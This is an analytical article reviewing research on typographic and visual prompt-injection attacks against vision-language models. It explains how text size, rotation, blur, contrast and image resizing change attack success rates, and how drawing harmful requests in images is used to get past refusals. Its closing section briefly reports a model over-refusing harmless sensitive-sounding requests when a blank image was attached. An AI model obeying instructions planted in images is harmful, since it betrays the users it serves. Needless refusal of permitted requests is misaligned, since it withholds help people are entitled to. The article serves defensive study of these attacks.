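# How font size, rotation, blur and contrast affect text attacks on vision-language models, and what controlled tests can predict

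## How text in an image reaches a model, and what varies on the way

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and outputs text or, when it operates a computer or a robot, actions. VLMs can read text in images, such as the words on a receipt, street sign or screenshot, so anyone who can put words in a model's input images may be able to influence it. A typographic attack places readable text in an image to make a model err or follow the attacker's instructions. The text may be on a web page, in an application window or on a printed sign.

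Text in an image changes before it reaches the model. Screens scale it, cameras blur it, and software usually shrinks the image. The visual condition is the combination of text size, angle, blur, contrast, lighting and noise in the image the model receives. Most tests of typographic attacks are controlled tests, in which the experimenter fixes the visual condition, typically by drawing clean letters in an image file and submitting the file directly.

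### From pixels to words

When someone sends a VLM a screenshot that exceeds a size limit, software scales it down. The system then cuts the image into a grid of small squares called patches. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns the patches into lists of numbers, and a small network called a projector converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and the user's typed question together and writes its answer piece by piece. *Hawkeye* (2026), which presents a VLM for reading illegible text, treats this sequence of encoder, projector and language model as standard.

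Patch size matters for small text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a trade-off in which smaller patches preserve finer detail but give the model a longer sequence to process, which takes more computation. Claude models use patches of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide. One large capital letter fills a patch of that size. At a 12-pixel font size, the same patch holds two lines of ordinary text with four or five characters each, or eight to ten characters in total. Some models merge patches before passing them to the language model. *LightOnOCR* (2026), a small VLM built for transcribing documents, merges each two-by-two block into one, which cuts the number of patches to a quarter.

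No separate text-recognition program (optical character recognition, or OCR) transcribes the image for the model at any point in this sequence. According to Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, the ability to read comes from training on web-scale data, and their experiments give some idea of where in the model it ends up. They took photographs containing text, painted the text out of a copy of each, and compared the internal activity of five VLMs on the two versions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions. When they deleted those directions from the running model, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model from Alibaba, at reading text in photographs fell by up to 69.6 percentage points. With deletions in the same range of layers, its accuracy at counting objects rose from 91.4% to 95.7%. In InternVL3.5-4B, however, deleting the text directions also reduced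 spatial reasoning accuracy, from 69.2% to 25.0%.

So reading is fairly separable from the rest of vision in some models and intertwined with it in others. All five models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. In both cases, an attacker's words in the picture enter the same internal stream as the user's words, and a filter has no transcript to check first unless the operator adds a separate OCR program.

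### Three goals, and three meanings of success

Typographic attacks differ in what the attacker wants, and the differences affect how to read every number about them.

The oldest kind of text attack adds a misleading word to an image. For example, someone writes "dog" on a picture of a cat and the model answers "dog". The word competes with the picture but doesn't give the model an instruction. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) built a large set of such images by printing a wrong object, colour, number or answer on photographs, then asked models multiple-choice questions about them. It also examined why the attack works on CLIP, an earlier type of model that scores how well captions match an image. When the only captions were "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat", CLIP chose the one that matched the written word. When the choices included a cat with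 the word "dog" written on it, CLIP chose correctly. Its encoder had captured both the animal and the writing, but neither of the original captions could describe both.

In a second kind of attack, the attacker is the user, who puts a harmful request in an image in the hope of getting past safety measures designed for typed text. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, rendered 1,000 such requests in black letters on white and sent them to four VLMs with a neutral typed instruction to follow what the image contained. They call this typographic prompt injection, a slightly misleading name because the user isn't injecting anything into someone else's session.

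Visual prompt injection in the narrower sense is an instruction to the model planted by someone other than the user. For example, a user asks an agent to book a hotel, and a banner on the hotel's page contains an instruction to do something else. Anthropic warns developers in its *Computer use tool* documentation that instructions on web pages or in images may override the user's. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, tested a simpler version without an agent. They printed on each photograph an instruction to answer a particular type of question with a particular word, then asked a question of that type.

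Studies usually measure these attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but they define success differently. For the drawn requests, Balakrishnan and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, judge each answer and count an attack as successful if the answer contained any information useful to someone with bad intent, even if it also contained warnings. For the printed instructions, Cheng and colleagues counted a success only when the answer matched the attacker's word exactly, so if a model obeyed and then added a sentence of its own, the attack would count as a failure. The 2024 study of misleading words instead reported lost accuracy, 42.07% on average. Accuracy can fall even if the model never gives the specific wrong answer the attacker wrote.

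These measures can give very different results for the same family of models. LLaVA, an open VLM, was one of the two models behind that large average loss in 2024. In the 2025 study, LLaVA version 1.6 had an ASR of nearly zero at every model size tested. Part of the gap may come from changes between versions. But a model that is easily distracted by a stray word can still be poor at following a printed instruction exactly, so an ASR near zero does not mean the model is safe from text in images. For a real agent, the natural measure is whether it clicked the link or sent the file.

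### The route through a screen

The quantity to track is effective text size, the height in pixels of the letters in the image the model processes after capture and resizing. It is easily confused with font size, which includes room above and below the letters. Capitals in a typical typeface are only about 0.7 times the font size, so text at a 16-pixel font size has capitals about 11 pixels high before capture and resizing.

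An attacker who owns the web page chooses the font, size, colour and position. One who can only post a comment or a product listing gets the site's font, though uploading an image may restore some of the choice. Other people control the browser's zoom setting, which resizes the page, and the display's pixel density, which determines how many physical pixels each nominal pixel becomes. On Macs that ratio is often 2, as Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) notes, so a screenshot has twice the width and height of the page's own measurements. Scrolling and other open windows also affect whether the text is in view, and neither side may have planned for them.

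Then the operator's software takes the screenshot, possibly compresses it, and resizes it. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, especially after several rounds. Resizing usually matters more, and model providers publish their rules for it. Claude models limit the number of patches per image. A 1920×1080 screenshot needs 69 × 39 = 2,691 patches. Models on Anthropic's standard tier allow 1,568, so the image shrinks to 1456×819, about three quarters of its original width and height. Claude 4.7 and later models allow 4,784 and take the same screenshot at full size. Upgrading the model may therefore make small text on a web page about a third larger in the image the model receives, without the attacker changing the page.

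Other providers give the operator more control. OpenAI offers detail levels for images. By default, its GPT-6 Astra keeps a screenshot of this size as it is, while the "low" setting shrinks it to fit within 512×512 pixels. For Google's Gemini models, the operator sets a budget of between 280 and 2,240 tokens (the units that a model processes) per image. Google's *Media resolution* guide recommends the highest level for agents that use a computer.

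The table shows the image size and letter height for the same web text, at a 16-pixel font size and normal browser zoom, in five set-ups. The image sizes are derived from the providers' documentation, and the letter heights are calculated by taking capitals as 0.7 times the font size.

| Screenshot and set-up | Image the model processes | Height of capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1920×1080, Claude 4.7 or later | 1920×1080 | 11.2 pixels |
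| 3456×2234 on a MacBook Pro (pixel ratio 2), Claude Code | about 1372×887 | 8.9 pixels |
| 1920×1080, Claude on the standard tier | 1456×819 | 8.5 pixels |
| 3840×2160 (pixel ratio 1), operator resizes to 1280×720 | 1280×720 | 3.7 pixels |
| 1920×1080, GPT-6 Astra at "low" detail | 512×288 | 3.0 pixels |

The MacBook row comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which automatically shrinks every screenshot. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* notes that no setting changes the target size, so even the operator has little control over it. The effective size varies almost fourfold across the table, although the attacker's page is the same in every row, and the attacker cannot see this variation.

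Anthropic's current computer tool includes a zoom action, on by default, that lets Claude request part of the screen at full resolution when text is too small in the ordinary screenshot. Text that was illegible in the screenshot may then become clear, provided that the model has some reason to look at that spot. For a screen agent that can zoom, effective text size can therefore change from one image to the next within a task.

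### The route through a camera

The attacker chooses a printed sign's typeface, size, ink and location. The operator chooses the camera, lens, mounting and later resizing, and usually the exposure settings. Much of the remaining variation is outside the control of either. Distance and angle change as a robot or car moves, clouds and street lamps alter the light, and vibration blurs the image while the shutter is open. The sensor adds noise, most visibly in the dark, and the camera's software may remove the thin strokes of small letters along with that noise.

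Distance has a simple effect on size. For a sign that faces the camera,

letter height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance.

This is the geometry of a pinhole camera, in which an object twice as far away appears half as tall. The focal length in pixels equals half the image width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle. A camera that takes images 1,920 pixels wide with a 90° view has a focal length of 960 ÷ tan 45° = 960 pixels.

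If a sign has capitals 5 cm high, they are 960 × 0.05 ÷ 1 = 48 pixels high in the image at 1 m, which is ample, and 9.6 pixels high at 5 m. If the operator's software then halves the image's width and height to save computation, the capitals at 5 m are only 4.8 pixels high. With the 0.7 ratio, capitals of 5 cm need a font size of about 7 cm, or roughly 200 points in a word processor. A lens with a narrower view has a longer focal length, so it would help the attacker by making the same sign larger in the image, but the attacker doesn't choose the lens.

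The formula gives only the height of text on a sign seen face-on. As the sign turns sideways, its letters keep roughly their height but get narrower, down to half their width at 60°. Tilting the camera keeps the letters' proportions but rotates the whole line of text, which is a separate difficulty. OpenAI lists rotated text, along with small text, among the things its models may misinterpret. Motion blur removes detail, and a pixel count doesn't measure that loss, so two signs with the same effective text size can differ a good deal in legibility, meaning whether a given model can recover the words.

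### Sizes inside a controlled test

Resizing can also alter a controlled test. Balakrishnan and colleagues drew text at font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels on 1024×1024-pixel images, and sent the same images to several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under OpenAI's documented rule for GPT-4o, at any setting except "low", an image whose shorter side exceeds 768 pixels is shrunk until that side measures 768. Claude's rule leaves the image at its original size, because it needs only 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. Text labelled 8 pixels would then have reached Claude with capitals 5.6 pixels high and GPT-4o with capitals 4.2 pixels high.

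Whether this happened depends on details that the paper does not give. The experimenters used Microsoft's Azure service, which may not have followed the providers' own rules. It would hardly matter at a font size of 20 pixels, but it could at small sizes, because in their results success rises steeply between 6 and 10 pixels. Reducing the letter height by a quarter there is enough to move a model from one side of the rise to the other. The camera example falls into the same range. Its 9.6-pixel capitals correspond to a font size of about 14 pixels in a test of this kind, and its 4.8-pixel capitals to about 7.

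## What each visual condition does to an attack

Balakrishnan and colleagues sent the same 1,000 harmful requests to each of four models at twelve font sizes. They then fixed the font size at 20 pixels and applied nine transformations, such as rotation and blur. Because the words stayed the same, a change in one model's ASR must come from the visual condition or from chance.

The requests came from a version of SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful prompts, in which each request uses a technique for getting past refusals. Most (58%) used jailbreak wording meant to persuade a model to ignore its safety training. Another 23% included character strings that an automated search had found effective against refusals, and the rest came from two methods that rewrite prompts automatically. The researchers kept only prompts that fit on the image at the largest font size, which excluded very long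 ones.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral-Large-3 ran on Azure with the guardrails turned off, and Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model, ran locally. The results therefore describe the models alone, and attacks might succeed less often against a deployed system that also filters inputs and outputs. The judge received at most the first 2,500 characters of each answer. A refusal, a bare safety warning or generic advice to consult a professional counted as a failed attack.

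### Size has a threshold

These are the ASRs, in percent, at each font size. The second column applies the ratio of 0.7 between capitals and font size.

| Font size (pixels) | Height of capitals (pixels) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
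| 12 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 18.8 | 75.5 | 42.7 |
| 14 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 18.6 | 72.6 | 41.4 |
| 16 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 17.4 | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| 18 | 12.6 | 6.6 | 17.8 | 74.5 | 44.1 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 22 | 15.4 | 6.6 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 46.6 |
| 24 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 16.7 | 74.8 | 46.4 |
| 26 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 18.3 | 74.6 | 45.3 |
| 28 | 19.6 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |

At 6 pixels the attack almost always fails against GPT-4o and Claude, but not against Mistral or Qwen. ASR rises steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and hardly changes above that. So enlarging text that is already legible helps the attacker very little here, while shrinking it slightly near the threshold can eliminate most of the ASR.

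Balakrishnan and colleagues put the critical threshold at around 8 to 10 pixels, where they think the models begin to read reliably. That is about right for GPT-4o and Claude, which at 8 pixels reach only 54% and 58% of their average ASR at 10 pixels and above. Mistral and Qwen already exceed 90% of theirs at 8 pixels, so for those two the threshold is lower. (GPT-4o may also have received smaller letters than the label indicates, because of the resizing rule described earlier.)

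Current models can read text at roughly the size where this rise begins. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on images that each showed a random five-character code on a small white label, which the model had to return exactly. On a canvas 1,024 pixels wide, all seven could read at least half the codes when capitals were 6 pixels high. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached half at 4.2 pixels and the open model Qwen3.8-27B at 5.4, which correspond to font sizes of about 6 and 8 pixels.

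Sonnet 5.5 therefore reads half the codes at a size where Sonnet 4.5 almost never gave a harmful answer. It's unclear whether the threshold for attacks has fallen too, because the tasks differ in two ways that have opposite effects. Vohra and Xu measured the height of capitals, and most letters in a sentence are lower-case and shorter. But the model can guess an unclear word in a sentence from its neighbours, which it can't do with a random code. Small text still weakens attacks on some recent models. In the agent tests of *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), attacks with 8-pixel text succeeded 7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 47% for text sized to fill a line.

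The eye exam also tests whether effective text size is the right quantity to track. Vohra and Xu showed Claude models the same codes on a canvas 8,000 pixels wide under two resizing rules, one keeping 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the other. If only the letters' final size mattered, the smallest readable text size should differ by the same factor. It differed by 1.73 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5, but on a canvas half as wide the factor was only about 1.55. Qwen3.8-27B fits the idea less well. Its smallest readable size grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the canvas grew, even though its host did not shrink those images. A small line of text may be harder to read because there is more image around it.

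Tests from 2024 showed that the threshold depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues printed wrong object names on photographs at font sizes from 3 to 15 pixels. Without the printed word, LLaVA-v1.5 and InstructBLIP, another open VLM, each named the object correctly 97.8% of the time.

| Font size (pixels) | LLaVA-v1.5 accuracy | InstructBLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 61.0% | 97.4% |
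| 9 | 47.6% | 94.8% |
| 12 | 42.6% | 72.8% |
| 15 | 40.0% | 62.2% |

The attack worked on InstructBLIP only when the text was larger than 9 pixels. Its encoder may be part of the reason. LLaVA's version of CLIP takes images 336 pixels wide, while the standard version takes 224, so the same printed word would be a third smaller in InstructBLIP's input.

LLaVA's accuracy fell by 16.6 points with text at a font size of 3 pixels, which is strange because capitals at that size are about 2 pixels high, too small to form most letters. Either the labelled sizes are not the sizes in the final image, or something other than reading the word lowered the model's accuracy. On counting questions, text of the same size lowered LLaVA's accuracy by less than one point.

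### How much the same test varies

Balakrishnan and colleagues report results for untransformed 20-pixel text in both halves of their study, and the two sets differ. Qwen's ASR is 48.2% in the size results and 43.4% in the transformation results. In the same order, the rates are 7.7% and 6.0% for GPT-4o, 16.4% and 18.0% for Claude, and 73.8% and 74.5% for Mistral. The paper includes no explanation for the differences and no error margins for these rates.

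Some variation between runs is normal because models usually generate text partly at random, so the same image can lead to a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. If each of the 1,000 answers is an independent draw, only one time in twenty should two runs of the same condition differ by more than about 2 points for GPT-4o, 3.4 for Claude, 3.8 for Mistral or 4.4 for Qwen. Qwen's gap of 4.8 points is slightly larger than that, so something else may also have changed between the runs.

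Differences smaller than these are not worth explaining. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that a gray background slightly improves the attack, from 6.0% to 8.1% on GPT-4o and from 43.4% to 44.0% on Qwen. They suggest that the gray may increase the text's contrast, but black letters have less contrast on gray than on white. Compared with the other run at 20 pixels, GPT-4o's gain shrinks to 0.4 points and Qwen's becomes a loss of 4.2 points, so the gray background probably has no effect.

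The most effective font size is also uncertain. Claude's ASR peaks at 10 pixels, 5.2 points above its value at 20 pixels, but chance alone can produce a gap nearly that wide between the highest and lowest of ten results. ASR is flat from 10 to 28 pixels, and that pattern is better evidence than any peak within the range.

Models can also read the same image differently a second time, even when refusal isn't involved. Vohra and Xu sent a tenth of their eye-exam images to the models again, and 84% to 100% of the repeated readings gave the same code, depending on the model and setting.

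### Rotation, contrast and noise

The next table gives the ASR, in percent, for text in a 20-pixel font under each transformation. The baseline comes from the same set of results.

| Transformation | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Inverted colours | 5.4 | 17.4 | 74.0 | 43.5 |
| Gray background | 8.1 | 17.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |
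| Half contrast | 7.6 | 14.9 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1 | 16.6 | 74.4 | 41.8 |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Rotation by 90° | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |
| Moderate blur (σ = 2 pixels) | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| Heavy blur (σ = 5 pixels) | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| Blur, noise and low contrast together | 3.0 | 3.2 | 44.6 | 28.7 |

In tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, a 30° rotation cuts Claude's ASR from 18.0% to 8.3%. This 54% fall is proportionally the largest among the four models. They nevertheless conclude that rotation hurts attacks on Mistral and Qwen while GPT-4o and Claude stay relatively stable. Claude looks stable only in percentage points, because its ASR started lower. In a blog post about the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues correctly say that a 30° rotation roughly halves the ASR for Claude, Mistral and Qwen.

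GPT-4o's stability at 30° seems real. Halving its ASR would have meant a drop of 3 points, which would probably have shown up with 1,000 prompts. The study doesn't establish why GPT-4o differs.

Lost detail also can't explain why rotation lowers the ASR as much as it does. Rotating an image by exactly 90° only moves its pixels, so the letters stay just as sharp, yet the ASR roughly halves for three of the models. Models presumably see far more upright text than sideways text in training. At 30° there are other possible causes, because software has to recalculate the pixels and the corners of the text may fall outside the image.

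Neither halving the contrast nor adding noise made much difference to any model. The contrast test was mild, though, because black on white has the greatest contrast a screen can show, and half of that is still easy to see. The paper doesn't report how strong the noise was, so a reader can't tell how it compares with the noise from a camera in the dark.

Tests that fade the text further find a large effect. In the 2024 study, a printed word at 20% opacity left LLaVA's accuracy nearly intact at 97.6%, but at 60% opacity it fell to 50.8%. (Cheng and colleagues attribute drops of 11% and 16.6% to 6-pixel text and 20% opacity in their text, but their detailed results show the two drops at 40% opacity and with 3-pixel text.) Cheng and colleagues' 2025 follow-up used printed instructions instead of single words, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B obeyed 49.0% of them at 25% opacity and 90.3% at full opacity.

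*Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) found effects in the same direction. It tested false claims of authenticity printed on pictures to mislead VLMs that judge whether an image is AI-generated. Raising the text's opacity from 5% to 95% increased the average ASR from 12.5% to 34.3%. Increasing the font size fivefold raised it from 22.7% to 36.6%, although the largest text often failed to render properly.

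Sensitivity to contrast varies by model. In *Repeat-After-Me*, nearly matching the text to its background reduced the ASR to zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but hardly changed it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An operator therefore can't assume that faint text is harmless to every model because it fails against one.

### Blur depends on the size of the letters

Heavy blur (σ = 5) weakened attacks on GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral more than any other single transformation did, while moderate blur (σ = 2) barely affected those on GPT-4o and Mistral.

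A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a bell curve, and σ is the width of that curve in pixels. Averaging weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones. For a pattern of dark and light stripes with f cycles per pixel, where one cycle is a dark stripe plus a light one, the share of the contrast that remains is

exp(−2π²σ²f²).

Letters alternate between ink and gaps, roughly like regular stripes, so the formula gives a fair idea of how much of their detail survives blur. At a font size of 20 pixels, a typical lower-case letter is about 10 pixels wide. Its coarsest detail is about one cycle across the letter, so f = 0.1. Moderate blur keeps exp(−0.79), or 45%, of the contrast at that frequency, and heavy blur keeps exp(−4.93), or 0.7%. For detail twice as fine, such as the separate strokes of an "m", even moderate blur keeps only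 4%.

So at σ = 2 the rough shapes of the letters are still there, and at σ = 5 they have almost vanished. This fits the results for Claude, whose ASR falls from 18.0% to 14.9% under moderate blur and to 0.7% under heavy blur. (The two figures of 0.7% have nothing to do with each other.)

The effect of blur depends on σ relative to the letter's width. If w is that width in pixels, one cycle per letter means f = 1/w, and the share of contrast left becomes exp(−2π²(σ/w)²). Halving the letter's width therefore has the same effect as doubling σ. The table shows the contrast left at one cycle per letter, assuming that letters are half as wide as the font size.

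| Font size (pixels) | Letter width (pixels) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 29% | 0.7% | below 0.01% |
| 10 | 5 | 45% | 4% | below 0.01% |
| 20 | 10 | 82% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 28 | 14 | 90% | 67% | 8% |

A description such as "moderate blur" is therefore meaningless without a letter size. The blur that was moderate for 20-pixel text would affect 8-pixel text as severely as the heavy blur affected 20-pixel text. The formula applies only to Gaussian blur. Real motion blur smears letters along the direction of movement and needs a different formula.

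Models also differ in how much they depend on fine detail. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) asked models to identify typefaces, a task that tests fine visual detail but involves no attacks. Gemini 3 Flash did best on clean images, at 66.7%, but lost 17.3 points under blur. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% under every degradation tested, including noise, compression and rotation. The paper attributes this difference to the stronger model's reliance on fine strokes, which blur destroys, and the weaker model's reliance on coarser shapes. If that also holds for reading words, a model's score on clean text is a poor predictor of how well it reads blurred text.

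Heavy blur leaves almost none of the detail in 20-pixel letters, but Qwen3-VL-4B still has an ASR of 25.2%, close to its 23.9% for 6-pixel text. The model may piece together enough of the request from word shapes and context, or it may misread the image and produce something that the judge, having been told the harmful intent, accepts as useful. Sending the model a blank image with the same typed instruction would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such control. Without that control, Qwen's lowest scores are a poor measure of how much it can read.

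### Conditions in combination

The study tests twelve font sizes with no transformation, and nine transformations at one size. These are 21 of the 120 combinations in a full grid of twelve sizes by ten conditions (the nine transformations plus the untransformed baseline). This is a sensible way to isolate each factor, but the results for the other 99 combinations can't be predicted from these 21.

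Suppose an image contains 8-pixel text with moderate blur. Mistral's ASR is 67.9% at 8 pixels, and moderate blur lowers it by one point at 20 pixels, so adding the two effects suggests an ASR of about 67%. The blur formula suggests a much lower rate, because the letters would lose as much contrast as 20-pixel letters do under heavy blur, where Mistral's ASR is 26.7%, and would also have fewer pixels to begin with. A reader who takes the two results separately would conclude that neither small text nor moderate blur stops the attack, and could overestimate the combined ASR by 40 points.

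The study's one combined condition shows how large such an error can be. For Mistral, moderate blur alone lowers ASR by 1.0 point, noise lowers it by 0.1, and half contrast raises it by 0.9. If these effects added up, the combination of blur, noise and low contrast would give an ASR of 74.3%, but the measured ASR is 44.6%. For Claude, the same calculation predicts 10.4%, but the measured ASR is 3.2%.

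The paper doesn't specify which blur the combination used, so this comparison assumes it was the moderate one. The heavy blur seems unlikely, because on its own it was more damaging than the whole combination for three of the four models and about equally damaging for the fourth, GPT-4o. An intermediate blur would account for some of the gap.

The losses from blur and low contrast should compound. Moderate blur leaves 45% of the contrast at one cycle per letter, and halving the text's contrast reduces that to about 23%. Noise added after the blur, as in a camera's sensor, doesn't shrink with the letters' contrast. Strokes that stood out from the noise at full contrast may therefore be lost in it, though the same noise would do no harm to sharp black text.

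Most earlier sweeps did not vary conditions together. Cheng and colleagues changed size, opacity or position one at a time in both of their studies. Their 2025 opacity tests, for instance, used the largest text in the study, so they do not show how text that is both faint and small performs.

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied font size and image width together. They planted an instruction in a document, turned the document into page images, and checked whether Qwen3-VL-8B replaced its answer with the attacker's phrase. They combined three font sizes (20, 26 and 32 pixels in the page's layout) with three widths for the finished image (704, 876 and 1,280 pixels). Raising the font size from 20 to 32 pixels at the middle width increased the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 25 points, as did widening the image from 704 to 1,280 pixels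 at the middle font size.

Extra width helped most when the type was small, and larger type helped less once the image was wide, so the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the two. A size threshold would produce this pattern, because both changes give each letter more pixels, and extra pixels help little once a letter is legible. Font size alone therefore doesn't identify the threshold. In the April sweep, Qwen3-VL-4B's results levelled off well below 20 pixels. The larger related model tested here was still gaining above 20 pixels, but the attack and the page resizing were also different.

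This experiment is a limited test of interaction because font size and image width both change the same quantity. It doesn't show how blur affects small text. Liu and colleagues also varied size only for Qwen, and a similar test would show nothing for some newer models. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, followed none of the planted instructions in page images at the default settings, so its ASR could not fall.

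Coarse images lowered Qwen's score for answering ordinary questions about the documents. With small type on the narrowest page, it scored 42.21 out of 100, compared with 48.72 at the default settings. An operator who shrinks images until an attacker's text is illegible will also lose some of the text that the user wanted the model to read.

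## Unread or refused: two reasons an attack fails

Shrinking an image until the attacker's text is illegible stops the attack, and so does a model that reads the text and refuses. The ASR is low in both cases. To tell them apart, it helps to write the ASR as a product:

ASR = P(read) × P(comply | read).

P(read) is the chance that the model recovers the words. P(comply | read) is the chance that it acts on them once it has read them. The equation assumes that a model can't carry out a request it hasn't read.

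An ASR of 6% could mean that a model reads 10% of the requests and complies with 60% of those. It could also mean that the model reads every request and complies with 6%. If the operator switches to a higher image resolution, the ASR could rise to 60% in the first case and would stay at 6% in the second.

The font-size results give rough estimates of both reading and compliance. ASR is nearly flat from 10 pixels upwards, as expected if the models can read almost everything at those sizes. In that case, each model's average ASR there estimates its compliance: 6.5% for GPT-4o, 18.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 74.1% for Mistral-Large-3 and 44.8% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Dividing each model's ASR at 6 pixels by its compliance suggests that GPT-4o could read about 5% of the requests at that size, Claude 7%, Mistral 20% and Qwen 53%. Mistral's ASR at 6 pixels is 50 times GPT-4o's. On these estimates, compliance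 accounts for a factor of about 11 and reading for only about 4.

This calculation can go wrong in two ways. First, reading is often partial. A model may read enough of a request to refuse it but too little to answer it, and a misreading may still count as a success, as it may have for Qwen under heavy blur. Second, compliance may change with the visual condition. If the model recognises a request as harmful only when the text is clear, sharper text would raise P(read) but lower P(comply | read), and the ASR could rise or fall.

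Measuring legibility separately, by comparing a transcription of the image with the original text, is safer. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) does this for an attack in which harmful text shares an image with other pictures. Each added picture leaves fewer pixels for the text, so reduced legibility could have caused a change in ASR. The researchers shrank 20 of these images to the sizes that two open models use. The average character error rate (the number of wrong, missing or extra characters divided by the length of the text) never exceeded 0.16, so the text stayed mostly readable. They note that the check only limits how much resolution could have mattered.

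### Typed and drawn requests

A model receives the words of a typed request directly, so it doesn't have to read them from an image. Balakrishnan and colleagues sent their 1,000 requests both as typed text and in images. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. The last column is the average over the ten font sizes from 10 to 28 pixels.

| Model | Typed | Drawn, best font size | Drawn, average at 10 pixels and above |
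|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 21.6 | 18.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0 | 75.5 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 |

GPT-4o could probably read most of the drawn requests at 20 pixels but complied with them less often than with typed ones. Its ASR was 7.7% for drawn requests at that size and 35.6% for typed ones. If poor legibility alone explained the difference, GPT-4o could have read only 22% of the drawn requests (7.7 ÷ 35.6), and enlarging the text to 28 pixels should have raised the ASR a lot. The ASR at 28 pixels was 5.7%. The same reasoning applies to Claude.

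In their blog post, Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the gap to stronger safety filtering in GPT-4o and Claude, but the results by attack method suggest another contributing cause. On GPT-4o, requests containing character strings found by automated search succeeded 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% when drawn. These requests are 23% of the prompts but account for about 58% of the total drop in successful attacks. The search tuned the strings as sequences of tokens, and the model represents the same characters differently when they arrive in an image. A string may therefore stop working even if the model reads every character and is no more careful than before. The success rate for requests from TAP, one of the methods that rewrite prompts automatically, fell less, from 71.2% to 38.4%.

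Qwen doesn't show this pattern. Its attack success rate on the requests with searched strings was 71.6% when typed and 72.9% when drawn, perhaps because it answers such requests whether or not the string works.

Researchers used to expect drawn requests to succeed more often than typed ones. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) argued that drawing a harmful request evades safety training because developers had trained the language model to refuse typed requests but had done little similar training with images. Across 500 harmful questions and six open VLMs, their drawn attack had an average ASR of 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for the typed questions. In a smaller test of 50 questions on GPT-4o, the ASR was 48% for the drawn attack and 28% for the typed questions.

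Gong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked, so their rates aren't comparable with rates from single attempts. One of the six models, CogVLM, went from 8.2% with typed questions to 87.0% with drawn ones. Its typed score was low because it mostly failed to understand questions that came without an image, not because it refused them. It often replied that the image contained no such information. Without CogVLM, the typed average is 52.1% and the drawn average 81.6%, so the gap narrows from 38 points to 29.

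Besides drawing the question as an image, FigStep also rewords the request and adds a typed prompt. When the researchers drew the original question and just asked the model to answer it, three of the models had ASRs of 0%, 26% and 4%, compared with 32%, 18% and 10% for typed questions. Drawing alone therefore did not reliably get past refusals even in 2023, but it raised ASRs when combined with FigStep's other changes. The full FigStep wording had ASRs of 60%, 30% and 0% when typed, and 92%, 90% and 82% when the harmful part was moved into an image.

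Many newer models refuse harmful text shown in an image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models with a neutral typed query and harmful text in an image, and the models' refusal rates ranged from 61% to 100%. The range was 10% to 93% for photographs of harmful subjects. The paper's explanation is that models refuse more often when they can read more harmful text in the image.

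### The effect of attaching any image

Tests that compare drawn requests with typed ones usually also change whether the model receives an image. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding an image by attaching a blank white one to typed requests without changing the words. On 100 harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 18% to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but rose from 48% to 81% for Pixtral 12B, an open model. The blank image also raised Claude's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from 12% to 63%.

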